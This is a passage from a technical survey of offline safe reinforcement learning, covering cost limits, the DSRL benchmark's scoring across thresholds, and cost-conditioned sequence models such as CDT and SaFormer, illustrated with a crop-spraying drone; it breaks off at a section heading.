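If the log holds flights of all three kinds, ε is $70 - 90 = -20$ at κ = 20 and $40 - 90 = -50$ at κ = 10. (The frontier is a maximum over single flights, so it is 40 at κ = 10 even though the mixed policy averages 50.) When ε is negative, a learner that seeks only reward will probably go over the limit.

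Now suppose that high speed spoils the spraying, so fast flights cover only 65 cells. At κ = 30, ε is $70 - 65 = 5$, and a learner that ignored cost would still choose medium flight. Medium flight would also be right for κ = 60 or κ = 600. More generally, when ε is positive, every logged trajectory at or above the limit earns less than the best one within it, so loosening the limit can't raise the frontier. Tightening it can still hurt, as at κ = 10, where ε in the same log is $40 - 70 = -30$.

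Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller ε makes a problem harder, though they compare values only within a single task. At κ = 10, ε ranged from −0.005 on CarRun to −0.281 on DroneRun across their five robot logs, as a fraction of the highest reward in each log. Meeting the limit on CarRun sacrifices almost no reward, and a policy cloned from the whole log incurred only about 1% of the permitted cost. Yet a sequence model trained on the same log earned slightly more reward than the best logged trajectory while incurring nearly 12 times the permitted cost. ε describes only the logged trajectories, so it can't rule out a policy that finds extra reward outside them.

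To test the conjecture, Liu and colleagues took the logs for AntRun and DroneRun and deleted the trajectories that exceeded the cost limit and had higher reward than those exactly at it. This raised ε from −0.040 to 0.189 on AntRun and from −0.281 to 0.102 on DroneRun. They then trained BCQ, BEAR and the Decision Transformer on both the full and reduced logs, with no cost constraint. The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that chooses actions to match a target reward. The costs below are multiples of the limit.

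| Learner | AntRun, full log | AntRun, reduced log | DroneRun, full log | DroneRun, reduced log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

After the deletion, every cost fell, and four of six results were within the limit, up from one. Average reward hardly changed for the Decision Transformer, but for BCQ it dropped from 79 to 62 on a scale of 0 to 100. The result fits the idea that these learners exceed the limit because the best rewards lie beyond it. It is weaker evidence for ε as a measure of difficulty, since the deletion also left fewer costly actions to copy. Deletion also doesn't help when the limit changes, because a log cut down for κ = 10 no longer contains the flights that a drone would need to learn from at κ = 60.

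### Retraining for each new limit

Retraining is the obvious remedy, and sometimes a good one. If a regulator changes the limit once a season, the farm still has the log, and a training run takes a night, then training a policy for the new κ is a good choice. The farm can also use whichever method works best at that κ, because the policy doesn't have to cover a whole range.

Retraining a policy for each threshold takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 gradient steps, so a separate run for each whole-number threshold from 25 to 75 would take 5.1 million steps. Retraining also requires the logged data, which an operator who bought a finished controller may not have. And no one can retrain a drone halfway through a flight. In the advertising system that Lin and colleagues studied, budgets ranged from 20 to around 2,000 and the system had to respond in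 real time.

Retraining doesn't guarantee a policy that meets the new limit either, because the cost estimates are still biased. The farm has to check each retrained policy before relying on it.

### Storing many policies

The farm could instead train several policies in advance and combine them. Yao and colleagues tried this with online training, in which a policy learns by interacting with the simulator. They trained policies for κ = 20, 40 and 60 and tested blends of them at every multiple of five from 10 to 70. For κ = 30, they weighted the policies for 20 and 40 equally. For κ = 10, they had to extrapolate, giving those two policies weights of 1.5 and −0.5.

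With a training method called TRPO-Lag, the blends exceeded the limit by an average of 4.5 units on BallCircle and 48 on DroneRun, but they were only 0.2 units over on AntRun. Doubling the number of stored policies to six reduced the average excess across four tasks only from 16.7 to 12.5, and on CarCircle the excess grew. Yao and colleagues blame the poor results on complicated robot dynamics and large action spaces. Averaging two good actions can produce a bad one. For example, if one policy steers left of a tree and the other steers right, the averaged action steers into the tree.

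A safer way to combine stored policies is to draw one at random before take-off and follow it for the whole flight. The expected cost is then the weighted average of the two policies' costs, so if both meet their own limits, a draw with suitable weights meets any limit in between. Wide spacing between the stored policies reduces reward but not safety. At κ = 20, a draw between slow and fast flight would spray about 54 cells on average, compared with 70 for medium flight. This method works only when the limit applies to the average cost. If every flight must stay within 10 seconds, as in Lin and colleagues' version of the problem, a draw that sometimes picks medium flight cannot be used.

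The draw also requires knowing each stored policy's actual cost, which may differ from the threshold it was trained for. With only a log, the farm has to estimate that cost from flights made by other policies. In their 2024 paper on policy switching, Chemingui and colleagues regard this as a bigger obstacle than the computation required, and they found current estimation methods too unreliable to ensure safety.

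Another option is to store one policy that takes $\lambda$ as an input and choose $\lambda$ after training. *HiBid* (2023), an advertising system, trains its bidding policy offline under many multipliers because a policy learned from the log alone doesn't generalise to unseen budgets. At deployment, it uses two evaluation networks to select a multiplier intended to keep spending within the budget, so the choice still depends on learned estimates.

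*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses real costs instead. Its multiplier starts at zero and rises or falls after each episode in proportion to how far the cost was above or below the limit. Suppose the drone used this rule at κ = 10, with each second over the limit adding 0.012 to $\lambda$ and each second under it subtracting the same. The first flight would be fast and would raise $\lambda$ to 0.6. Twelve medium flights would follow, each adding 0.12, before $\lambda$ passed 2 and the drone slowed down. It would then repeat a cycle of two slow flights for every medium one, which is the best mixture for this limit. The farm would have found the right multiplier without retraining, but only after 13 flights in a row over the limit.

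### Few experiments run the old policy under a new limit

Bai and colleagues describe the policies from most earlier methods as tied to one threshold, and Liu and colleagues call it obvious that such methods can't adapt to others. Researchers rarely measure how much worse these policies do at other thresholds. In simulation, Lin and colleagues instead retrained BCQ-Lag and CPQ for each of five thresholds, and Chemingui and colleagues (2024) also trained a separate agent for each threshold when a method couldn't adapt.

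A policy that doesn't take the cost threshold κ as an input has the same average reward and cost whatever the threshold, so researchers have a reasonable excuse for not rerunning it at each one. Where they have retrained one method for several thresholds, the difference between the published rewards is a rough estimate of the reward a user would lose by keeping the policy trained for the tighter threshold when a looser one applies.

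Lin and colleagues ran a ten-day advertising trial on a real bidding platform, with records sampled from 29,660 advertisers. Retraining for every budget was impractical, so they trained BCQ-Lag and CPQ once, at the average budget in the data. BCQ-Lag violated the advertisers' constraints on 22.9% of trajectories and CPQ on 20.8%, compared with 14.7% for Lin and colleagues' own adaptive method.

The trial can't show how many of the violations came from the mismatched threshold, because the methods differ in much besides their ability to adapt. Two other adaptive methods had violation rates of 18.7% and 21.5%, and the second rate is higher than CPQ's. Isolating the effect of the mismatch would require comparing a single method's fixed policy with one retrained at each threshold.

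## How does the DSRL benchmark measure safety across thresholds?

Researchers usually compare adaptive methods with retrained ones on DSRL, which supplies both a log and a simulator for each of its 38 tasks. They train a policy from the log alone, then run it in the simulator to measure its true reward and cost. (A farm could only do the second step by flying the drone.)

### What the agents do

| Simulator | Tasks | Logged trajectories | Longest episode (steps) | Test limits κ |
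|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

Sixteen of the SafetyGymnasium tasks have a small robot, called Point or Car, moving around a floor with obstacles. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation describes one of the floor tasks. At each step the robot earns

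$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta ,$$

where $D$ is its distance from a target and $\beta$ is a constant, so it gains by approaching and loses by retreating. It also gets a bonus whenever it reaches the target. At the first difficulty level the floor has eight hazards, which incur cost, and a vase, which doesn't. The second level has ten hazards and ten vases, and the vases count too. The simulator places everything at random, so the straight line to the target is sometimes clear and sometimes runs through a hazard.

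BulletSafetyGym has four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and two kinds of task in DSRL, Run and Circle. In Run, according to Bullet-Safety-Gym, the agent earns reward for running down an avenue between two boundaries. It can pass through the boundaries, but it incurs cost when it does so or when it exceeds the speed limit set for that agent. This resembles the earlier example of a drone choosing between slow, medium and fast flight.

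In MetaDrive the agent drives a car through traffic. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the reward is mainly for progress along the lane towards the destination, with a further amount when the episode ends. Liu and colleagues list collisions, leaving the road and speeding as the sources of cost. The nine tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic.

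### Logs made by sweeping the threshold

To produce the logs, Liu and colleagues trained policies in the simulators with online safe learning algorithms and recorded the policies' behavior. They drew from a set of seven algorithms, including several with PID-controlled multipliers, and gradually raised or lowered the cost threshold during training. They also forced the policies to keep some randomness in their actions, because a policy that settles too early stops exploring and can't adjust when the threshold changes. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a standard driver model drove the car.

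They then merged the recordings for each task and thinned them with a *density filter*. The filter plots each trajectory by its total cost and total reward, then deletes some of the points where many crowd together. If a drone had made 1,000 flights with a total cost of about 50 and only 20 with a total cost of about 10, the filter would remove many of the first group and keep all of the second. After thinning, the 38 logs hold just over 75,000 trajectories.

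This procedure gives DSRL unusually good *coverage*, meaning that its logs contain episodes with many different combinations of cost and reward. A threshold-conditioned policy can learn how to act under a cost threshold of 20 only if some logged episodes have a cost of about 20, and the sweep was designed to produce such episodes. An ordinary log would not necessarily have this coverage. For example, if a farm's pilots always flew under the same battery rule, most of their flights would have similar costs.

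Methods retrained for each threshold also benefit from DSRL's broad coverage, since BC-Safe needs enough trajectories within each limit to copy. But a method trained for one κ mainly needs good data near that κ, while an adaptive method needs it across the whole range. I therefore expect success on DSRL to overstate how well an adaptive method would do on a log that wasn't designed to cover that range.

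The test limits are also fairly undemanding, because none exceeds the highest cost in the corresponding log. The loosest CarRun limit comes closest to exceeding it, since both are 40. At that limit, BC-Safe removes no trajectories and is the same as ordinary behavior cloning on the full log.

Good coverage on the plot of reward against cost can be misleading in tasks where outcomes depend heavily on chance. In Goal, a robot that happens to start with a clear path can reach the target with zero cost, even if its policy would usually drive through hazards. This randomness makes the trade-off between reward and cost hard to see, but Liu and colleagues note that the trade-off reappears when each expert policy's results are averaged over several episodes.

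### The two scores

DSRL rescales reward so that tasks with different units are comparable. If $R_\pi$ is the policy's average total reward, its *normalised reward* is

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} ,$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for the task. These two numbers stay fixed for each task even when researchers delete part of its log. Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. CPQ scored −1.01 on AntVelocity, far below the worst reward on record.

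A safe policy often cannot reach a normalised reward of 1, because $r_{\max}$ does not depend on cost. In the earlier three-speed example, slow, medium and fast flight sprayed 40, 70 and 90 cells. Medium flight is the best policy at κ = 20, but its normalised reward is $(70-40)/(90-40) = 0.6$. At κ = 60 the best policy scores 1, so a reward of 0.6 may be the best possible at one threshold and poor at another.

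The *normalised cost* is the average total cost $C_\pi$ as a multiple of the limit:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \delta}{\kappa + \delta} .$$

Here $\delta$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when κ is zero, and is zero otherwise. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The DSRL code uses undiscounted totals.

Later papers have mostly kept this definition of safety, even when their methods aim for a stricter one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains its policy with information about which individual states are safe, but still evaluates it by average cost per episode to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

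### Three limits and one average

Liu and colleagues test each method at the three limits listed above for its simulator, a procedure they call *constraint variation evaluation*. At each limit, they use three training seeds (different random starting points for training) and run 20 test episodes per seed. A published score is therefore an average over $3 \times 3 \times 20 = 180$ episodes.

In the DSRL benchmark, BC-Safe, BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE need a separate training run for each cost limit. With 38 tasks, three limits and three seeds, that comes to 342 policies per method. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model, takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, so it needs only one policy per task and seed, or 114 in all. For each task and seed, the benchmark therefore compares one CDT policy, used at all three limits, with three policies from each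 other method, each trained for a single limit.

The averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose a policy ignores the limit and always incurs a cost of 15. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, it scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The mean is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

An adaptive policy, by comparison, has costs of 11, 21 and 41 at the same three limits. Its scores are 1.1, 1.05 and 1.025. The mean is 1.06, so the policy counts as unsafe, even though it adapts to every change in the limit and exceeds each limit by only one unit.

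| Policy | κ = 10 | κ = 20 | κ = 40 | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 15 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.875 | safe |
| Costs 11, 21, 41 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.025 | 1.06 | unsafe |

More generally, a policy with a constant cost $C$ passes whenever

$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{40}\right) \le 1 , \quad \text{that is, } C \le 17.1 .$$

For the SafetyGymnasium limits, the cut-off doubles to 34.3. In both cases, a policy can exceed the strictest limit by about 71% and still pass. A policy whose cost is always 15 leaves most of its allowance unused at κ = 40, which might lower its reward there, but readers can't tell that from a single averaged reward.

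Liu and colleagues single out BCQ-Lag on PointGoal1 for earning a high reward while staying safe, but it probably went well over the cost limit of 20 and had an average below 1 only because it stayed well under the limit of 80. Its average normalised cost was 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.46 in the 2024 journal version of the paper. A policy with a cost of about 34 at every limit would have similar results. Its normalised costs at limits of 20, 40 and 80 would be 1.68, 0.84 and 0.42, which also average 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.52.

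The pattern is even clearer for COptiDICE. When cost is the same at all three limits, the standard deviation of the three scores is 53% of their mean. On the four SafetyGymnasium Circle tasks, COptiDICE's published standard deviations are all between 52.9% and 53.7% of the mean. That is hard to explain unless its policies incurred almost the same cost whatever limit they were trained for. On CarCircle1, for example, the figures imply a cost of about 196 at each limit. The average score of 5.72 on that task shows that COptiDICE was unsafe, but not that retraining it for a different limit made no visible difference.

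(This reading doesn't work for every column. BC-All, a clone of the whole log, can't respond to the limit either, yet its standard deviations on the same tasks are 2% to 17% of the mean. Its scores may come from a single limit.)

Publishing the score at each limit separately would fix this. Some later papers avoid the problem by testing fewer limits. Chemingui and colleagues keep DSRL's two scores, three seeds and 20 episodes in their work on O3SRL, but their main comparison uses only κ = 5. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports raw costs on 15 tasks against budgets of 20 or 25, using five seeds and confidence intervals. Readers can see how each method did at the limit tested, but learn little about how it would respond to a different one.

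### The 2023 results

The table below gives normalised reward and then normalised cost for the original baselines, averaged over all the tasks in each simulator.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
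| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-Safe was the only method with an average cost below the limit of 1 in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym. CDT earned considerably more reward, but its cost was slightly above the limit in both. In MetaDrive, CDT matched the reward of BC-All while staying within the limit. BEAR-Lag and CPQ were safe in MetaDrive only because they hardly drove.

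These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since later methods such as TraC have done better than BC-Safe. But the old baselines have a few oddities that still matter because new papers use them.

Two sets of SafetyGymnasium averages are in circulation. The main table in Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper covers only 15 of the 21 tasks. On those, CDT scored 0.48 for reward and 1.01 for cost, BC-Safe scored 0.27 and 0.60, and CPQ scored 0.36 and 3.15. The choice of tasks affects the ranking, because CPQ earned more reward than BC-Safe on the 15 tasks but less on all 21. The six missing tasks include AntVelocity, where CPQ did badly.

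Averaging over tasks also hides failures, as averaging over limits does. CDT's average cost in MetaDrive is 0.80, but its cost on medium roads with dense traffic is 2.41. Counting the tasks on which a method's cost is below 1 is more informative. BC-Safe achieved this on 31 of the 38 tasks, CDT on 21 and CPQ on 20. Liu and colleagues write that BC-Safe stays below 1 on all tasks, but their results contain seven exceptions, the worst being 3.38 on CarCircle2.

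The task's design also had a large effect. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym both have a task in which a car follows a circle, and they define it in nearly the same way. BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ had cost scores of 0.84, 0.95 and 0.33 in BulletSafetyGym, but 1.38, 1.73 and 2.29 on the easier of the SafetyGymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps make learning harder, though they didn't vary the two separately to check.

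Liu and colleagues wanted to see the best each baseline could do, so they chose its settings by running trial policies in the simulator, an advantage a real offline user would lack. They tuned the safety settings, such as the strength of the cost penalty, with κ at 40, the loosest limit in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. These settings may therefore suit the stricter limits less well.

### Thinner, skewed and corrupted logs

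DSRL also includes filters that make a log worse in a controlled way. Liu and colleagues ran three sets of experiments with these filters on the SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym tasks and reported average results for each simulator.

The data-density test varied the percentage of each log's trajectories used for training. Most methods incurred less cost as the amount of data grew. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT still performed well on sparse logs. This is mildly encouraging for adaptive methods, but the test removed trajectories from across the plot, so the remaining data covered the same broad range more thinly. It doesn't show what happens when a whole range of costs is missing.

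Another filter can delete trajectories from a chosen region of the plot. Liu and colleagues note that it could remove a band of costs so that researchers can test a threshold inside the gap, which would be a much harder test of adaptation. In their own experiments, they instead deleted the highest-reward trajectories from one half of the cost range. Deleting them from the lower-cost half made a "tempting" log, in which high reward was available only at high cost. In BulletSafetyGym, this usually led to policies with high reward and high cost. Deleting them from the higher-cost half made a "low-reward" log, and the policies' costs tended to fall.

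The outlier test imitates lucky or faulty records. The filter picks 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories and relabels each with a high reward and a cost below the limit. It's as if some of the fast flights in the farm's log were listed as spending only 15 seconds above the safe speed when they really spent 60. The actions in those trajectories are still dangerous, but BC-Safe would now keep and copy them. Several methods got much worse as the share of false records rose. In SafetyGymnasium, CPQ's reward fell a lot and its cost rose.

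## How can a sequence model be given a cost limit at deployment?

A policy can be steered after training if it learns to take a target as an input. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) used a target for reward. Two papers from 2023 added a target for cost and were among the first to show that one policy, trained only on logged data, could follow several cost limits.

### Asking for a return

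The Decision Transformer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Here the sequence is a trajectory. Each step supplies three items: the state, the action, and the *return-to-go*, which is the reward still to come,

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T ,$$

where $T$ is the last step. For a logged flight this is easy to compute, because the flight is over. If it sprayed 70 cells in total, its return-to-go is 70 at take-off and 55 once it has sprayed the first 15.

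Training is close to behaviour cloning. The network receives the last $K$ steps and predicts the logged action in each state, without a critic or Bellman updates. Unlike a behaviour-cloned policy, it also receives the return-to-go, so it can learn that flights with 90 cells to come tend to go fast and flights with 40 tend to go slowly.

Future rewards are unknown at deployment, so the user sets the initial target to the return they want. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target, and the network uses the reduced target to predict the next action.

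Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from a sequence model on Atari games and simulated robots, and the achieved return followed the requested return closely. The two returns were almost equal on Pong and two of the robots. On the game Seaquest, the model could sometimes exceed the best return in its training data.

This looks much like imitating a chosen part of the log, and the Decision Transformer paper compared the two. On a set of robot tasks, cloning only the best 10% of the data scored 56.7 on average and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On four Atari games, with far less data, the Decision Transformer beat the best such clone on three. A reasonable first picture is therefore that the user picks which trajectories to imitate *after* training, while the network still learns from all of them. The recent history also matters. With only the current step as input, the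 Pong score fell from 106 to 2.5, perhaps because earlier steps help the network identify which of the logged policies it is imitating.

### Adding a cost

The obvious extension is a fourth item per step, the *cost-to-go*, $\hat C_t = c_t + c_{t+1} + \dots + c_T$. In training it is the cost that the logged trajectory went on to incur. At deployment the user sets it to κ at the start, and then both targets fall as the episode proceeds:

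$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t , \qquad \hat C_{t+1} = \hat C_t - c_t .$$

The second rule is the one for the remaining budget, so at deployment the cost-to-go *is* the remaining budget. Suppose the farm asks for 70 cells with at most 20 seconds above the safe speed:

| Moment | Cells just sprayed | Seconds just spent | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | – | – | 70 | 20 |
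| After stretch 1 | 15 | 3 | 55 | 17 |
| After stretch 2 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 8 |
| After stretch 3 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 3 |

The second stretch went badly, perhaps because of a gust. The drone now has to spray 45 cells with 8 seconds left, which perhaps no pilot ever managed. Two targets that were sensible at take-off can become impossible to meet together in mid-flight, and the network then has to miss one of them.

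A sequence model given a target cost as an input often misses it. Liu and colleagues trained a plain Decision Transformer with a cost-to-go input on five robot tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and set the limit to κ = 10. Its average cost was 4.42 times the limit, and it exceeded the limit on all five tasks. It did worst on CarRun, where it incurred about 118 units of cost in a 200-step episode. Each step there adds at most one unit, so the car broke a rule on more than half of the steps.

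Bai and colleagues and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both attribute the problem to treating return and cost the same way. The network learns to match both numbers, though the user means the return as a goal and the cost as an upper limit.

### Relabelling impossible requests

Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) keeps the four items per step and makes two changes. One is to add training examples of what to do when the two targets conflict.

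Take a request for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, when no logged trajectory with that cost earned anything like 90. CDT looks up the best logged trajectory that costs at most 10, that is, the one on the Pareto frontier. Say it earned 50 and cost 8. The algorithm copies it, leaves every state and action as they were, and adds $90 - 50 = 40$ to each return-to-go and $10 - 8 = 2$ to each cost-to-go:

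| Point in the trajectory | Return-to-go, original | Return-to-go, relabelled | Cost-to-go, original | Cost-to-go, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 90 | 8 | 10 |
| Partway | 30 | 70 | 5 | 7 |
| After the last step | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2 |

The copy goes into the training data as an ordinary example. The network learns from it to respond to a request for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10 by flying the best flight within the cost limit, even though that flight earns less than 90.

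Adding the same amount at every step gives exactly the numbers that would appear at deployment. If a user asked for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10 and the drone flew this trajectory, subtracting the real rewards and costs would leave 70 and 7 partway, and 40 and 2 at the end.

To make many such examples, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a cost $\kappa_i$ at random between the lowest and highest trajectory cost in the log.
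2. Draw a reward $\rho_i$ at random between the best logged reward at that cost and a set maximum.
3. Find the trajectory $\tau^*$ with the highest reward among those costing at most $\kappa_i$.
4. Add $\rho_i - R(\tau^*)$ to its returns-to-go and $\kappa_i - C(\tau^*)$ to its costs-to-go, and append the copy to the log.

This is the only part of CDT's training that gives cost priority over reward. Everywhere else the network just learns to predict logged actions.

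Step 3 looks for the single best trajectory, so a lucky one can mislead it. If a reckless flight happened to incur almost no cost, it would sit on the frontier and the algorithm would copy it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues tried two protections. The first picks a trajectory at random from those near the frontier point, with closer ones more likely to be picked. The second deletes trajectories that have few neighbours on the plot of reward against cost, which is the reverse of the thinning used to build DSRL.

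They tested both on DroneRun after falsely relabelling between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost. With the first protection, cost stayed between 0.31 and 0.86 times the limit. With the second, it stayed within the limit up to 1.5% relabelling and reached 1.32 times the limit at 2%. They don't report results for CDT without either protection on the same corrupted data, so it's hard to say how much of this robustness came from the protections.

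### Random actions

The other change is to the output. The plain Decision Transformer gives one fixed action for each input. CDT gives a normal distribution over actions, with a mean and a spread that both depend on the recent steps, and draws the action from it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ -\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) \; - \; \omega\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\big) \big],$$

where $o_t$ is everything the network receives at step $t$: the two targets, the states and the earlier actions from the last ten steps. The first term rewards giving high probability to the logged action. In the second, $H$ is the *entropy*, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and $\omega$ sets how much that counts. The entropy term discourages the network from becoming too sure of one action.

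Liu and colleagues offer a conjecture about why randomness would make a policy safer, and illustrate it with a small example. A state allows three actions with rewards 1, 2 and 3 and costs 0, 0 and 10, and the third action never appears in the log. A policy that extrapolates from the first two wrongly treats the third as the best action, with zero cost. If the policy is deterministic, it takes the third action every time, at a cost of 10. If it chooses randomly in proportion to reward, it takes that action half the time, at an average cost of 5.

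The example shows that randomness can reduce the harm from a mistake, but CDT's normal distribution doesn't work like the random policy in the example. It has a single peak, so if the peak is at a bad action, most sampled actions will be close to that action. Another possible reason for the benefit is the training loss. A fixed-action transformer usually trains on squared error, which weights errors equally in every state. When a network also predicts the spread of its action distribution, its loss gives less weight to errors in states where the logged actions vary a lot.

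### Five tasks at one limit

Liu and colleagues compared CDT with versions that each lack one part, on the same five tasks at κ = 10. Rewards are on a scale of 0 to 100, and costs are multiples of the limit. Each task's score is an average over 60 episodes.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 1 |
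| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 |
| CDT with fixed actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 |
| Plain transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 |
| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 |

The entropy term hardly matters, but relabelling and random actions both do. Relabelling has the more consistent effect, since without it the cost exceeds the limit by between 35% and 89% on every task. With fixed actions instead of random ones, the cost averages 4.55 times the limit, mostly because of CarRun, where it is 17.53 times the limit. On the other four tasks the fixed-action version averages 1.30 times the limit, compared with 1.45 for the version without relabelling.

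A later experiment gives similar evidence. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines CDT's relabelling with critics, and its ablation includes a transformer with the critics switched off. On HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward within a speed limit, adding relabelling cut this transformer's cost from 1.49 to 0.65 times the cost limit and raised its reward from 0.04 to 0.54. On a hard driving task with dense traffic, relabelling made little difference (cost fell from 1.00 to 0.94 times the limit).

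Liu and colleagues also tested relabelling by holding the target cost fixed and raising the target reward. With relabelling, the reward and cost levelled off and the policy stayed within the limit. Without it, the cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit.

About half of CDT's advantage in reward over BC-Safe comes from DroneRun, where CDT scored 64 and BC-Safe 33. On CarRun, their scores were less than two points apart. To check that CDT does more than copy good data, Liu and colleagues also cloned only the trajectories near the Pareto frontier. That clone had a higher reward than CDT (88.9), but its cost was 2.24 times the limit, unsurprisingly, because the frontier includes high-cost as well as low-cost trajectories. Cloning only the best trajectories within the limit would have been a closer test, but they don't report one.

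The five tasks also turned out to be a kind sample, given how often CDT exceeded the limit on the full DSRL suite.

### Sweeping the target cost

The table covers a single threshold, which BC-Safe can also handle. To test adaptation, Liu and colleagues took the trained CDT policies, kept the target reward fixed, and varied the target cost from low values to values above any in the logged data.

Multi-task behaviour cloning, used as a baseline that can adapt to different cost limits, is about the simplest threshold-conditioned policy. It treats each cost level as a separate task. During training, it appends the trajectory's total cost κ to every state and clones the logged actions, which gives a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \kappa)$. At deployment, the user sets κ to the desired cost limit.

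When the target cost was within the range of the data, CDT's actual cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. The clone also adapted somewhat. The two diverged when the target exceeded the highest logged cost. CDT's cost leveled off, while the clone's cost rose sharply on CarRun and its reward dropped sharply on the other tasks.

A user would want this flattening out. If no logged flight spent more than 60 seconds above the safe speed, a limit of 100 seconds should produce roughly the same flight as a limit of 60. Still, limits outside the range of the data are easier to handle when they are looser than when they are tighter, because any policy that keeps to the logged behaviour already satisfies a looser limit.

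CDT also has several advantages over the clone in this comparison. The clone has no return target, so at κ = 20 it imitates good and bad flights with a cost of 20 alike. The only state it receives is the current one, and its κ stays at 20 even when the drone has already accumulated a cost of 18. Any of these differences, or the missing relabelled examples, could explain the gap. The sweep is therefore good evidence that CDT's cost responds to its target, but weak evidence about which ingredient is responsible.

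Hu and colleagues repeated this kind of sweep on different tasks in 2026. CDT again earned more reward when the cost target was higher, but it went over the cost limits on CarButton1 and PointButton1, two SafetyGymnasium tasks.

### What the user still has to supply

CDT needs a target reward as well as a cost limit, and κ alone doesn't determine what that target should be. If a farm asks for too few cells, the flight is overly cautious. If it asks for too many, it relies on the relabelled examples to keep the cost down. Liu and colleagues list badly chosen targets among CDT's limitations. Hu and colleagues describe choosing them as extensive trial and error, which for a farm means a real flight for each trial.

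CDT also must receive every reward and cost as soon as it occurs, or it can't update the targets. A drone can measure how long it has been speeding, but it's less clear how it would count freshly sprayed cells in flight. In some applications, the cost isn't known until days later.

### SaFormer: predicting the return and checking the action

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires the user to supply only the cost limit, and the network determines the target return.

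SaFormer has two inputs for cost. One is the cost-to-go, which falls during the episode as in CDT. The other is the original limit, which stays fixed, so the difference between the two tells the network how much cost the episode has already incurred. At each step the method then does the following:

1. From the limit, the cost-to-go and the recent steps, the network predicts a distribution over returns-to-go and draws 128 candidates from it.
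2. For each candidate return, it draws an action.
3. A second transformer, which serves as a cost critic, predicts the future cost of each action.
4. The method discards every action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget and takes the surviving action with the highest candidate return. If none survives, it draws again.

Suppose the drone has 12 seconds left and the network proposes three actions. The first has a target of 50 more cells and a predicted cost of 15 seconds, the second 42 cells and 11 seconds, and the third 30 cells and 4 seconds. SaFormer discards the first and takes the second.

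The cost critic learns without Bellman updates, which avoids the feedback of errors described earlier. It is trained to predict the logged cost-to-go from the recent states and actions, with a penalty if its prediction rises from one step to the next, since the remaining cost cannot increase. However, it predicts the cost that the *logged* policies incurred, which may differ from the cost SaFormer will incur. SaFormer also doesn't check the candidate returns, so step 4 favours the highest candidate return among the actions that appear to meet the cost limit.

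### How demanding were SaFormer's limits?

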